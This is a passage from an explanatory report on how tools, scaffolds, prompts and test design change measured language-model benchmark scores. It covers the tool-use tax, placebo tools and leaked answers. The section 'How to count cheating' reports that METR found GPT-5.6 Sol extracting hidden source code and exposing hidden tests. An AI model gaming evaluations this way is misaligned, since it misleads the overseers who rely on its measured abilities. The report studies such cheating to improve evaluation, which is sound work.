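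Their headline figure for GPT-5-nano, a loss of about 44 points without tools, is less reliable. The model averaged 38.1% without tools and 82.0% with code execution, a calculator and web search together. With code execution alone, it averaged 57.7%. Python can do anything a calculator can, so the other 24 points probably reflect some further difference between the runs. The 82.0% matches the model's score on the benchmark's leaderboard, where it ran at maximum reasoning effort.

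### Models that handle the tool badly

Even on calculation-heavy tasks, a tool can help only if the model does its own part correctly. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, includes 1,100 questions that require a clinical calculation. Each gives a patient's note and asks for one value, such as a risk score or an estimated due date. The average score without tools was 43.9%.

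Some of the questions apply a formula, which Python can compute exactly if the model finds the right numbers in the note. Others count how many criteria a patient meets. HAS-BLED, for example, estimates the risk of serious bleeding from a list that includes high blood pressure and a previous stroke. Adding up the criteria is trivial, but deciding from the note which ones apply is difficult. Writing a program for such a question helps little and adds a step in which the model can make a mistake.

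Live-SWE-agent, a software-repair agent, has the model write its own tools while it fixes a bug. This raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76% but lowered GPT-5-nano's from 44% to 14%. GPT-5-nano gained 26 points from code execution on BeyondBench's hard problems, but designing a tool, checking it and then using it to fix a bug involves more steps that can fail.

Some small models struggle even with plain tool calls. Srivastava and colleagues report a 41.2% success rate at managing tools for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5. A weak model can therefore have the most to gain from a tool but be unable to use it well enough to benefit.

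### Calls that cost more than they return

A model can also lose accuracy simply because it has to work through tool calls. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They tested it on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the early experiments, with distracting sentences added by another model. Some of these sentences give irrelevant background, and others introduce a similar person or thing that a reader could confuse with the right one. The only tool was a calculator.

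To find where the accuracy went, the researchers ran each model under four conditions:

1. The model reasons in words and has no tools.
2. The prompt uses the style for tool calls, but there is still no tool.
3. The model can call a calculator, which returns a placeholder instead of a result.
4. The calculator works.

If A₁ to A₄ are the scores under the four conditions, the total effect of the tool splits into three parts:

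A₄ – A₁ = (A₂ – A₁) + (A₃ – A₂) + (A₄ – A₃)

The brackets measure the effect of the prompt style, the effect of the calling procedure and the gain from real results, in that order.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in words | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Prompt style, in points | –0.6 | –12.8 | –4.0 |
| Calling procedure, in points | –54.2 | –27.6 | –37.9 |
| Real results, in points | +21.4 | +24.8 | +27.8 |
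| Score with the calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

All three models scored more than 20 points higher with the working calculator than with the dead one, but they did better still with no calculator. The placeholder returned by the dead calculator may confuse a model. If so, the loss attributed to the calling procedure includes some harm from the broken tool, and the gain attributed to real results includes the removal of that harm. This doesn't affect the total loss of 14 to 33 points, because A₃ cancels out of the sum.

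GPT-4.1-mini made 2,500 attempts in each condition. With the calculator, it solved about 55 problems that it had missed when working in words, but missed about 408 that it had solved in words. The calculator had little to add because these models could already do most of the arithmetic. In 50% to 70% of the failed attempts, the model had completed too few calculations to reach the answer.

GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% when given a calculator that returned the correct final answer, below the 90.7% it scored when reasoning in words. It therefore often failed to request the answer or to pass it on.

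The distractors don't seem to cause the loss, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a problem of distracting input. On what appear to be the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% reasoning in words and 75.4% with the calculator, a wider gap than with the distractors. The choice of tool probably matters more. A calculator works out one expression per call, so a five-step problem may need five calls. In PAL, Codex wrote a single program for the whole problem and gained 6 points on the same set of questions.

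The performance loss also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, models with tools for searching and reading the text lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

A small program recovered part of the loss on GSM8K. When the model is about to answer, the program predicts whether it has stopped too early and, if so, makes it take another step with the tool. With this program and an added reflection step, Qwen3-4B rose from 50.6% to 74.9% on the test questions, closing three quarters of the gap to reasoning in words. The same additions closed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

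### A tool that the question doesn't need

A tool can lower a model's score even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory, in ten subjects. They gave six models each question with and without a related tool that could not answer it. For example, a model might have a weather lookup tool when asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The last column shows the score with the tool when the prompt also contained an instruction about how to treat tools.

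| Model | No tool | Tool available | Called the tool | Tool available, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

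Llama's failures look like the familiar mistake of calling a tool unnecessarily, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in fewer than 8% of trials. Without a tool, it could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. When it had the weather lookup, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would score well on a test that checks only whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool.

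Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. The results by subject fit this explanation, since the losses were greatest where the tool was most closely related to the question. Integration was one of the two worst subjects, with a median score of 37% across the six models. The tool computed definite integrals, but the question asked for an indefinite one.

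The instruction is better evidence, because the researchers added it to otherwise identical prompts. It says that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge, and that the model should answer directly when a tool doesn't fit. (The paper calls this one sentence but prints four.) The average score with the tool rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss.

The instruction lowered some models' scores on a second set of 500 questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4% of these questions, down from 94.4%, and its score fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. But Llama's rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, so the same wording can discourage one model from using a tool and help another use it well.

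When the conversation already contained a successful tool call, the models corrected 410 of the 1,056 answers that had become wrong when the tool was added, but they got 232 answers wrong that had stayed right. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Grading errors by the Gemini model that judged the answers are unlikely to explain drops of 30 points or more, because each question had a single checkable answer.

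Each of these tools did one narrow thing, and a model could mistake a tool's subject for a limit on what it should answer. A Python interpreter has no particular subject, so the experiment doesn't show that an interpreter would suppress answers in the same way.

### Feedback without a plan

Running a program in an interpreter shows whether it worked, but if it failed, the model still has to think of something better to try. In tests with unfamiliar programming languages, extra interpreter calls helped only the agents that were already making progress.

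An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose attempts are independent, and one agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, while another has a 0.1% chance because it doesn't understand the language. After fifty attempts, the first agent has a 92% chance of having solved the problem and the second has a 5% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that learns from an error message can raise its chances as it goes, while one that can't interpret the message may repeat the same mistake until its budget runs out.

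On CheckerBench, too, being able to test its work did little for an agent that lacked the library of written instructions.

Weaker models don't always waste extra turns, however. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that could make tool calls over several turns with agents that had to make them all in one. The extra turns added 4.4 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and nothing for Qwen3-32B. Extra turns seem to help when a model has a workable approach but hasn't finished. GSM8K's grade-school word problems are easy enough for both models to have a workable approach, but the smaller one more often needed a second chance to finish.

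A poor plan can also look successful, as when models on PYMATH gave a numerical search in place of a proof.

### What predicts a gain

The gain from a tool is the share of tasks the model solves only with the tool, minus the share it solves only without the tool. An evaluator can estimate both shares by running the same tasks each way and comparing each pair of answers. This gives more information than the average alone, because a gain of zero may mean that the tool changed nothing or that it fixed as many answers as it broke.

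Tools help most when a program can do a step exactly and the model often gets it wrong in text, as on BeyondBench's hard problems. PRBench had few steps that a program could do exactly, and on GSM8K the models could already do those steps without tools. A task's field is a poor guide to whether tools will help. A shell raised scores on the banking, consulting and legal tasks in APEX-Agents, so some work in the same fields as PRBench does benefit from running code.

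Part of the loss depends on the model and on the design of the calls. A model loses less if its developer trained it with the same kind of tool and if one call can replace several. The prompt should also make clear that the model may answer without the tool.

The tool-use tax is the finding least likely to hold for stronger models. The smallest of the three models lost 33 points and the other two lost 14 to 16, but none of the three was among the strongest models of 2026. The newer models in E-Bench completed more than half of their tasks using only fixed calls, with dozens of calls per task, so they evidently manage long series of calls far better than a model that stops halfway through a word problem. GPT-5-nano's collapse in Live-SWE-agent also looks like a limit of small models, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained from the same design.

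The effect of unnecessary tools may last longer, because it was not smaller in stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none. Differences in training are a more likely cause than differences in ability, so a newer model would have to be tested with and without the tool to see whether it has the problem.

The PRBench result should hold for questions that require only judgment, however strong the model, because a program can't help answer them. The large gains on BeyondBench are more likely to shrink. If models learn to carry out long procedures reliably in text, as they did with the calculations on AIME, code will help less on problems of the same size. But Srivastava and colleagues can make the problems larger, and a program's advantage grows quickly with size. A Tower of Hanoi with seven disks takes 127 moves, and one with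 20 takes more than a million.

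## How much of a measured gain is due to the tool itself?

A model's score can rise after a developer adds a tool for reasons other than the tool itself. The version with the tool may get more attempts, find the answer in a file it wasn't meant to read, or be compared with a text-only version weakened by a poor prompt. Most of these effects exaggerate the gain, but a few hide part of it. The best evidence that a tool can cause a gain comes from a 2026 experiment that gave small open models either working code-search tools or placebo tools that returned random results. The working tools helped seven of the nine models. The placebo tools made no detectable difference to most of the models and harmed two.

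### Extra attempts and tokens

A tool usually comes with an agent loop, which gives the model more tokens and more chances to correct itself. To separate the tool's effect from the loop's, an evaluator can give the text-only system the same budget to spend on repeated attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) made this comparison on 216 Codeforces problems published after the tested models were released, with a limit of $2 per problem for each method. One method used SWE-agent with a terminal, either in a single run or in three runs that shared the budget. The other repeatedly asked the model to write a complete program without tools. The repeated attempts without tools solved more problems than either agent setup at every budget, and also did better per model call.

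They compare methods with a single number. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, its value is

–ln(1 – p) / c

With a large budget, the method with the highest value has the best chance of at least one success. In an invented example, a text-only answer costs $0.05 and works 10% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and works 50% of the time. Their values are 2.1 and 0.7. For $1, the text-only system gets 20 attempts and an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for the agent.

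The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that solves 10% of a set may solve the same problems every time, in which case repetition adds nothing. The experiment also favored repeated writing because a problem counted as solved if the Codeforces judge accepted any attempt, so the text-only system never had to work out which of its programs was right. Outside a contest, running the programs is one way to do that.

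On other tasks, a larger budget does little without the tool. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) switched off code execution partway through a long reasoning problem but let two Qwen3 models keep their history and revise their answers. Their accuracy on the next step stayed between 0% and 0.4%, no better than a random guess (1 in 220). *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) had models propose patterns to explain the two games. With about the same number of tokens, three of four models scored higher on average when they got feedback on earlier proposals than when they made independent ones, though each average covers only three short runs.

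Comparing results at equal budgets can also make a tool look better. In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), running Python sometimes shortened the models' work on mathematics because a few lines of code replaced long calculations in text, but accuracy barely improved. Comparing accuracy alone would not show this reduction.

### Answers left in the repository

An agent that can explore a computer may find the solution there, and a text-only system can't, so the resulting bias always favors the tool. Git, the program that records changes to a software project, can store later versions alongside the one that contains the bug. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the public test environments of SWE-bench Pro had kept this later history, which raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9 points.

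*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same leak in a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The preparation software had removed the later history from Python projects but not from the others, so an agent could use the number of a proposed change in the task description to look up the fix. The researchers ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after closing the leak. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. A gain of a few points on a benchmark with this flaw could therefore be entirely due to the leak.

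Evaluators have tried to keep agents from looking up the solution in different ways. When comparing three tool sets, Yang and colleagues replaced each project's history with a single snapshot and added the hidden tests only after the agent had stopped. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) banned web access and the commands `git log` and `git show`. Where the commands could not be disabled, it counted a successful run as failed if the agent had used either one. This rule may understate the gain, since programmers also use those commands legitimately to read a project's earlier history.

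Web search creates a similar problem. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels, in which a search returns links that reveal the benchmark's name, a page with context about the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. Researchers can detect all three by checking which pages an agent found.

Memory is harder to exclude, because the model has it in every version of the test. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) removed familiar cues from the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and agents then spent far more of their budget finding the right code. A remembered fix can raise the score with or without tools, so memory could increase or decrease the measured gain. Tasks newer than the model avoid this problem.

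### The wording of the prompt

The wording of a question can change whether a model uses a tool it has been given. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models in five subjects, each with five wordings that did not mention tools. One question asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. Qwen3-8B called the atom-counting tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted in prose, used up its tokens without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong.

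They measured the effect on comparisons between models. If D(w) is one model's score minus another's under wording w, the wording spread is

S = largest D(w) – smallest D(w)

On the molecule questions, the median spread was 17 points when the models could call tools and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. The same information was available in both conditions, so most of the instability came from whether a model called the tool.

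The same mechanism can change a tool gain. The score with a tool equals

a₀ + c × (a₁ – a₀)

where c is the share of questions on which the model calls the tool, a₁ is its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a₀ is 50%, a₁ is 98% and the tool-free baseline is 53%. (The numbers are invented.) A wording that leads the model to call the tool 95% of the time gives a gain of about 43 points. If the model calls it only 60% of the time, the gain is about 26 points. A single prompt can therefore exaggerate or understate the gain, and an evaluator can find out by trying several wordings and recording how often the model calls the tool.

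The interface matters too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly used calls written as plain text. When they used the models' own tool-call format, they detected no such widening on the molecule questions in the three model families they tested. Their models had 4 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models may decide more consistently.

### Training with the tool

A model trained to use a tool might come to depend on it. Its score without the tool would then be too low, and the measured gain too large. The published experiments suggest that this doesn't happen much, at least to small models. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained two models to use tools and then tested them on GSM8K without any. One scored 91.4%, compared with 91.6% before the training, and the other scored 85.6%, compared with 85.3%.

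Some models also become more accurate without the tool while they learn to use it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports this for DeepEyes, a model that can crop an image and zoom in. During training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V*, a visual test. The trained model called the tool on more than 94% of questions but gained little from it, and on V* it did slightly worse with zooming than without.

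The most direct check is to train the same model twice, once with the tool and once without it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) did this with two vision models and found that, for each model, both versions scored about the same when tested without tools. When the prompt described the zoom tool but forbade its use, however, accuracy fell by 5.8% for one model and 13.0% for the other. Using that condition as the baseline would overstate the gain from the tool, because part of the gain would be recovery from a confusing prompt. Nobody outside the companies can retrain the largest commercial models this way, so it is unknown how much, if at all, training with tools has lowered their scores without them.

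### Training for one scaffold

A model trained in one scaffold can also do worse in another. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran open models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds, using software that lets any model work in any of them. Four of the models had extra training on software repair, and two of those, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained only on runs recorded in the OpenHands scaffold. The table also shows the two base models from which the four were trained.

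| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

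Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored only 8.4% in OpenCode because the scaffold could not parse its tool calls, so in most runs the model never carried out an action. An evaluator who tested SWE-Lego only in OpenCode would conclude that an agent scaffold hardly helps it.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the extra training causes the variation across scaffolds, since the base models' scores differ less. The base models' scores do differ less in points, but this is less clear on other scales. Between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, the odds of success fell by a factor of 4.7 for the base model Qwen3-32B and by only 3.3 for SERA-32B, which was built from it. The trained models also beat their base models in 11 of the 12 comparisons outside OpenHands. Most of the OpenHands scores come from other people's reports, so some of the differences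 may come from how those runs were done.

They attribute the losses to differences in how scaffolds organize planning. Having two of the trained models write a plan before starting raised scores by only about 2 points, compared with the 14 points that Nebius lost in OpenCode. Plans from a stronger model helped more, but they also add some of that model's skill. Training a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that included plans improved its results in scaffolds it had not seen.

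### How to count cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, had a time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability, which was 50% here and 80% in AISI's cyber tests. The figures come from the evaluation group METR (2026), which normally uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

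METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
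| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

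The rule for scoring cheating affects tool gains as well as time horizons. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks. A text-only system has no environment to exploit, so its score is the same under all three rules. Counting cheating as success exaggerates the tool gain. Counting it as failure may understate the gain, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The best remedy is to fix the loophole and run the tasks again. Until then, an evaluator can report the gain under each rule.

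### Gains that reach publication

Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment in which a tool helped than one in which it made no difference. The evidence that this affects reported tool gains is indirect. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies design choices in language models, notes that positive results are more likely to be reported, and that noisy estimates are more likely to look large and so attract attention. After correcting for these biases, it found that the average effects of the design choices were small.

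Suppose a tool truly adds 3 points, and many teams each test it on two separate sets of 100 tasks, one with the tool and one without, with scores near 50%. The measured difference has a standard error of about 7 points from chance alone, so a gain must be about 14 points to be statistically significant. If only significant gains are published, every published figure will be more than four times the true gain.

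Missing details make such errors hard to spot. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reports an average disclosure score of 0.38 for papers on agent benchmarks, against 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark. The agent papers scored lower partly because they left out details of the scaffold and the cost. The audit found no false statements.

### A placebo for code search

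*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026), a study of nine open models and 170,500 runs, addresses several of these problems. Bellam fixed his hypotheses, tests and criteria before he drew the test tasks. He registered them publicly after the main runs had finished, but before he read any results.

For each of 500 tasks, a model read a bug report from SWE-bench and had to list the functions that a programmer would need to change. It succeeded if the first ten entries in its list included all of those functions. The tasks came from outside SWE-bench Verified. In the basic condition, the model could search for text, read files and list folders. In the full condition, it also had three code-search tools. One found the ten functions or classes closest in meaning to a description, one looked up a name, and one showed which parts of the code call, contain, import or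 inherit from each other. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition.

The placebo condition gave the model three extra tools with the same names and output format as in the full condition, and the same limit of 30 turns. However, every result from these tools was a random function or class from the same project. Any difference between the real and placebo tools must therefore come from the information they return.

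| Model | Basic search | With extra tools | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 | 4.4 to 7.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 | 5.4 to 10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 | 7.6 to 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 | 4.6 to 9.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 4.9 to 9.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 | 0.7 to 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 | 5.7 to 10.5 |
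| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 | 4.6 to 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 | –0.6 to 2.9 |

The gain for Qwen3-32B just missed Bellam's significance threshold, which he adjusted for the number of tests he ran. Gemma 4 12B failed to submit an answer in 55% of its runs, so its result is little evidence of the tools' effect.

The real tools beat the placebo for every model except Gemma 4 12B. For most models, the placebo scored within about 1 point of basic search. It lowered scores by 2.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.4 for Gemma 4 E2B, presumably because the random results misled them. The study also tested the popular claim that a small model with good tools can match a large one without them. Qwen3-4B with the extra tools scored 4.6 points below Qwen3-32B with basic search, and the gap ranged from 0.4 to 7.4 points across three wordings of the prompt.

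Bellam found that larger models gained less from the extra tools because basic search alone had more often shown them all the right functions. It did so in 63% of runs for Qwen3-32B and 27% for Qwen3-1.7B. Small models also made less use of the functions they saw. When he put the right functions into a search result before the model's first turn, the score rose by 21.4 points for the 32B model and 6.9 for the 1.7B model. Hiding the right functions from the extra tools' output removed most of the gain from those tools.

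Some of the gain for small models came from formatting. Qwen3-1.7B gave at least one valid location in 35% of runs with basic search and 70% with the extra tools, which print locations that a model can copy. Among runs with a valid location, the gains of most Qwen3 models shrank to 2 or 3 points. But the placebo printed locations in the same format and did not help, and all nine models gained when Bellam scored only whether they named the right files.

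The results partly held under other conditions. On 300 tasks created after the release of every model, Qwen3-4B gained 11.4 points and Gemma 4 E4B gained 5.1, but Qwen3-32B gained only 0.7, which could be due to chance. In a second scaffold, built around a shell, Qwen3-32B gained about four times as much as in the first (10.2 points instead of 2.6), because without the extra tools it searched less well there than in the first scaffold.

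### What a placebo can show about cause

The models gained because the tools helped them find the right code. The experiment rules out longer prompts, more text to read and the mere presence of a tool as explanations. This conclusion applies to finding code with search tools, for models of up to 32 billion parameters, and doesn't show that the models repaired more bugs. In a separate check, a model that received the right files fixed only 2 of 100 bugs.

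Interpreters and shells need their own placebo tests, and the closest experiments support a similar conclusion. The CheckerBench agent scored 26 points lower when it could not see the results of running code. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included tools that always returned "no information". The table shows the average accuracy of the six models they tested.

| Subject | Reasoning without tools | Tools that return nothing | Working tools |
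|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 53% | 44% | 92% |
| Graphs | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Music notation | 43% | 42% | 55% |
| Financial tables | 70% | 45% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 77% | 65% | 68% |

In every subject, the models did better with working tools than with empty ones, so the information the tools returned helped. But on financial tables and mathematics, they did even better with no tools. A program could answer the molecule and graph questions outright, but on financial tables and mathematics the models still had to combine the results, and working through tool calls hurt their performance more than the information helped. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with their calculator.

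Comparing a tool with a placebo shows why the tool changes the score, but a comparison with the plain model is needed to tell whether the tool is worth having. A placebo can lower the score, so using it as the only comparison can exaggerate the benefit. Gemma 4 E2B scored 12.5 points higher with real results than with random ones, but only 8.1 points higher than with basic search.

### A clean measurement

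An evaluator who wanted to know how much a tool adds could combine the controls above:

1. Run the same model with and without the tool. In the runs without it, remove the tool from the prompt completely.
2. Give each version the same budget in tokens or dollars. Let the text-only system spend it on repeated attempts, and choose its final answer without using the answer key.
3. Add a placebo with the same name, format and turn limit as the real tool.
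4. Repeat everything with several wordings, and record how often the model calls the tool.
5. Use at least two scaffolds, including one close to the scaffold the developer used in training.
6. Choose tasks newer than the model, remove later versions of the code, and check any web searches for leaked answers.
7. Decide before the runs how to score cheating, and publish an interval for the difference between the versions.

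The interval should use the fact that both versions attempt the same tasks. The gain is again the share of tasks that the model solves only with the tool (b) minus the share it solves only without it (c). With n tasks,

standard error = √((b + c – (b – c)²) / n)

and the 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose b is 8% and c is 3%. With 1,000 tasks, the gain is 5 points with an interval from 3.0 to 7.0. With 100 tasks, the interval runs from –1.4 to 11.4, so the tool might even do harm. Models also give different answers from run to run. In Bellam's study, this variation made up 38% to 89% of the variance in a task's measured gain, so each task needs several attempts.

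None of the studies covered so far meets all seven conditions. The table shows how five of the more careful ones compare.

| Study | Equal budget | Placebo | Several prompts | Several scaffolds | Fresh tasks | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellam | Same turn limit | Yes | Three, in one test | Two, for two models | 300, for three models | Intervals on the gain |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Token limits | Yes | Five | Two interfaces, for three model families | Molecule and graph questions only | Intervals on scores and spreads |
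| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No | None in the main results |
| Dong and Shigida | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Intervals on success rates |
| Yang and colleagues | Time limit only | No | No | Two, each with its own model | Computation tasks only | Paired tests |

Bellam comes closest to isolating the tool's effect, though he tested only small models and search tools. Yang and colleagues controlled carefully for leaks but did not test models without code execution.

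The larger gains in the earlier sections come from studies with weaker designs. PYMATH and E-Bench compared each model with and without code on the same tasks but had no placebo, and Naptime changed the prompt and the tools together. Their largest gains, such as the 69 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained on buffer overflows with a single attempt, are much larger than the biases measured here from leaked answers (up to 8 points) or prompt wording (a median of 17 points). Gains below about 10 points could come from any of these biases.

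## How much more do evaluators get from the same model with a better scaffold?

In published comparisons, better software around a model has raised its score by as much as 29 percentage points. In most of these comparisons every version could already run code, so the difference is an elicitation gap rather than a gain from adding tools. The gap varies widely between models and does not reliably shrink as models improve. More elaborate scaffolds can also lower a score.

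### Why a score is a lower bound

Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the skill or because the scaffold cut off output it needed, stopped it too early or described a tool badly. Someone with more time may later get better results from the same model, so evaluators treat a score as the least it can do.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do. METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in the original time-horizon study and less on the others. Some of the bounds are therefore probably closer to the model's true ability than others, and a comparison between two models partly reflects how much scaffold tuning each received.

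Leaked answers and cheating break this reasoning, because they produce successes that don't reflect the ability being tested. Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks also breaks it. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on the same 100 tasks, and each would solve half of such tasks in the long run. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average by luck. To avoid this, an evaluator can tune the scaffold on one set of tasks and report the score on another.

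### Gains measured in training compute

A gain of 10 points on a mathematics test and one of 10 points on a programming test may not be equally impressive. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used for training to get the same improvement without the new tool, prompt or scaffold. Evaluators can find it in four steps:

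1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score.
2. Measure its score again with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model of the same family would reach that higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 50% alone and 60% with a new scaffold, and an otherwise similar model trained with five times the compute scores 60% alone. The scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is then 5.

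A sister model with exactly the right score is rarely available, so Davidson and colleagues mostly calculated lower bounds. Toolformer, for instance, is a small model given further training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests is therefore more than 20. Toolformer did not improve noticeably on translation, even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there is about 1.

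Where they had two scores for models of different sizes, they could also interpolate. In one case, a model trained with about 200 times the compute scored 72% on a mathematics test instead of 52%. A better way of choosing among candidate answers added 8 points to the smaller model's score. If the score rises by the same amount each time the compute doubles, those 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

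times the training compute. The table shows some of their other estimates, all for models from 2023 or earlier.

| Technique | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which can use a web browser | About 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
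| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |

The one-time costs of building a better scaffold are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. Many people who could never afford to train such a model could therefore improve one. Running costs can rise a great deal, but that matters less to someone who needs the model to succeed only once.

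The multipliers are much less precise than they look. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, whose developers may have picked tests that favored their technique. A multiplier can also be large because extra training hardly helps on a particular test. If ten times the compute adds only 2 points, a scaffold that adds 4 points gets a compute-equivalent gain of 100. One of their interpolations, for a model that used majority voting and had extra training on scientific papers, was 1.2 million, and they doubted such figures.

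A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model equal to one trained with 20 times the compute, because training compute improves a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator improves it at arithmetic. For many agents, evaluators can't calculate the unit because the plain model scores zero at any size, the same missing-baseline problem as with the flight booking.

Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to extend this analysis to forecast how such gains grow over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone would have to run experiments, especially on how well several improvements combine.

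### METR's GPT-4 agents

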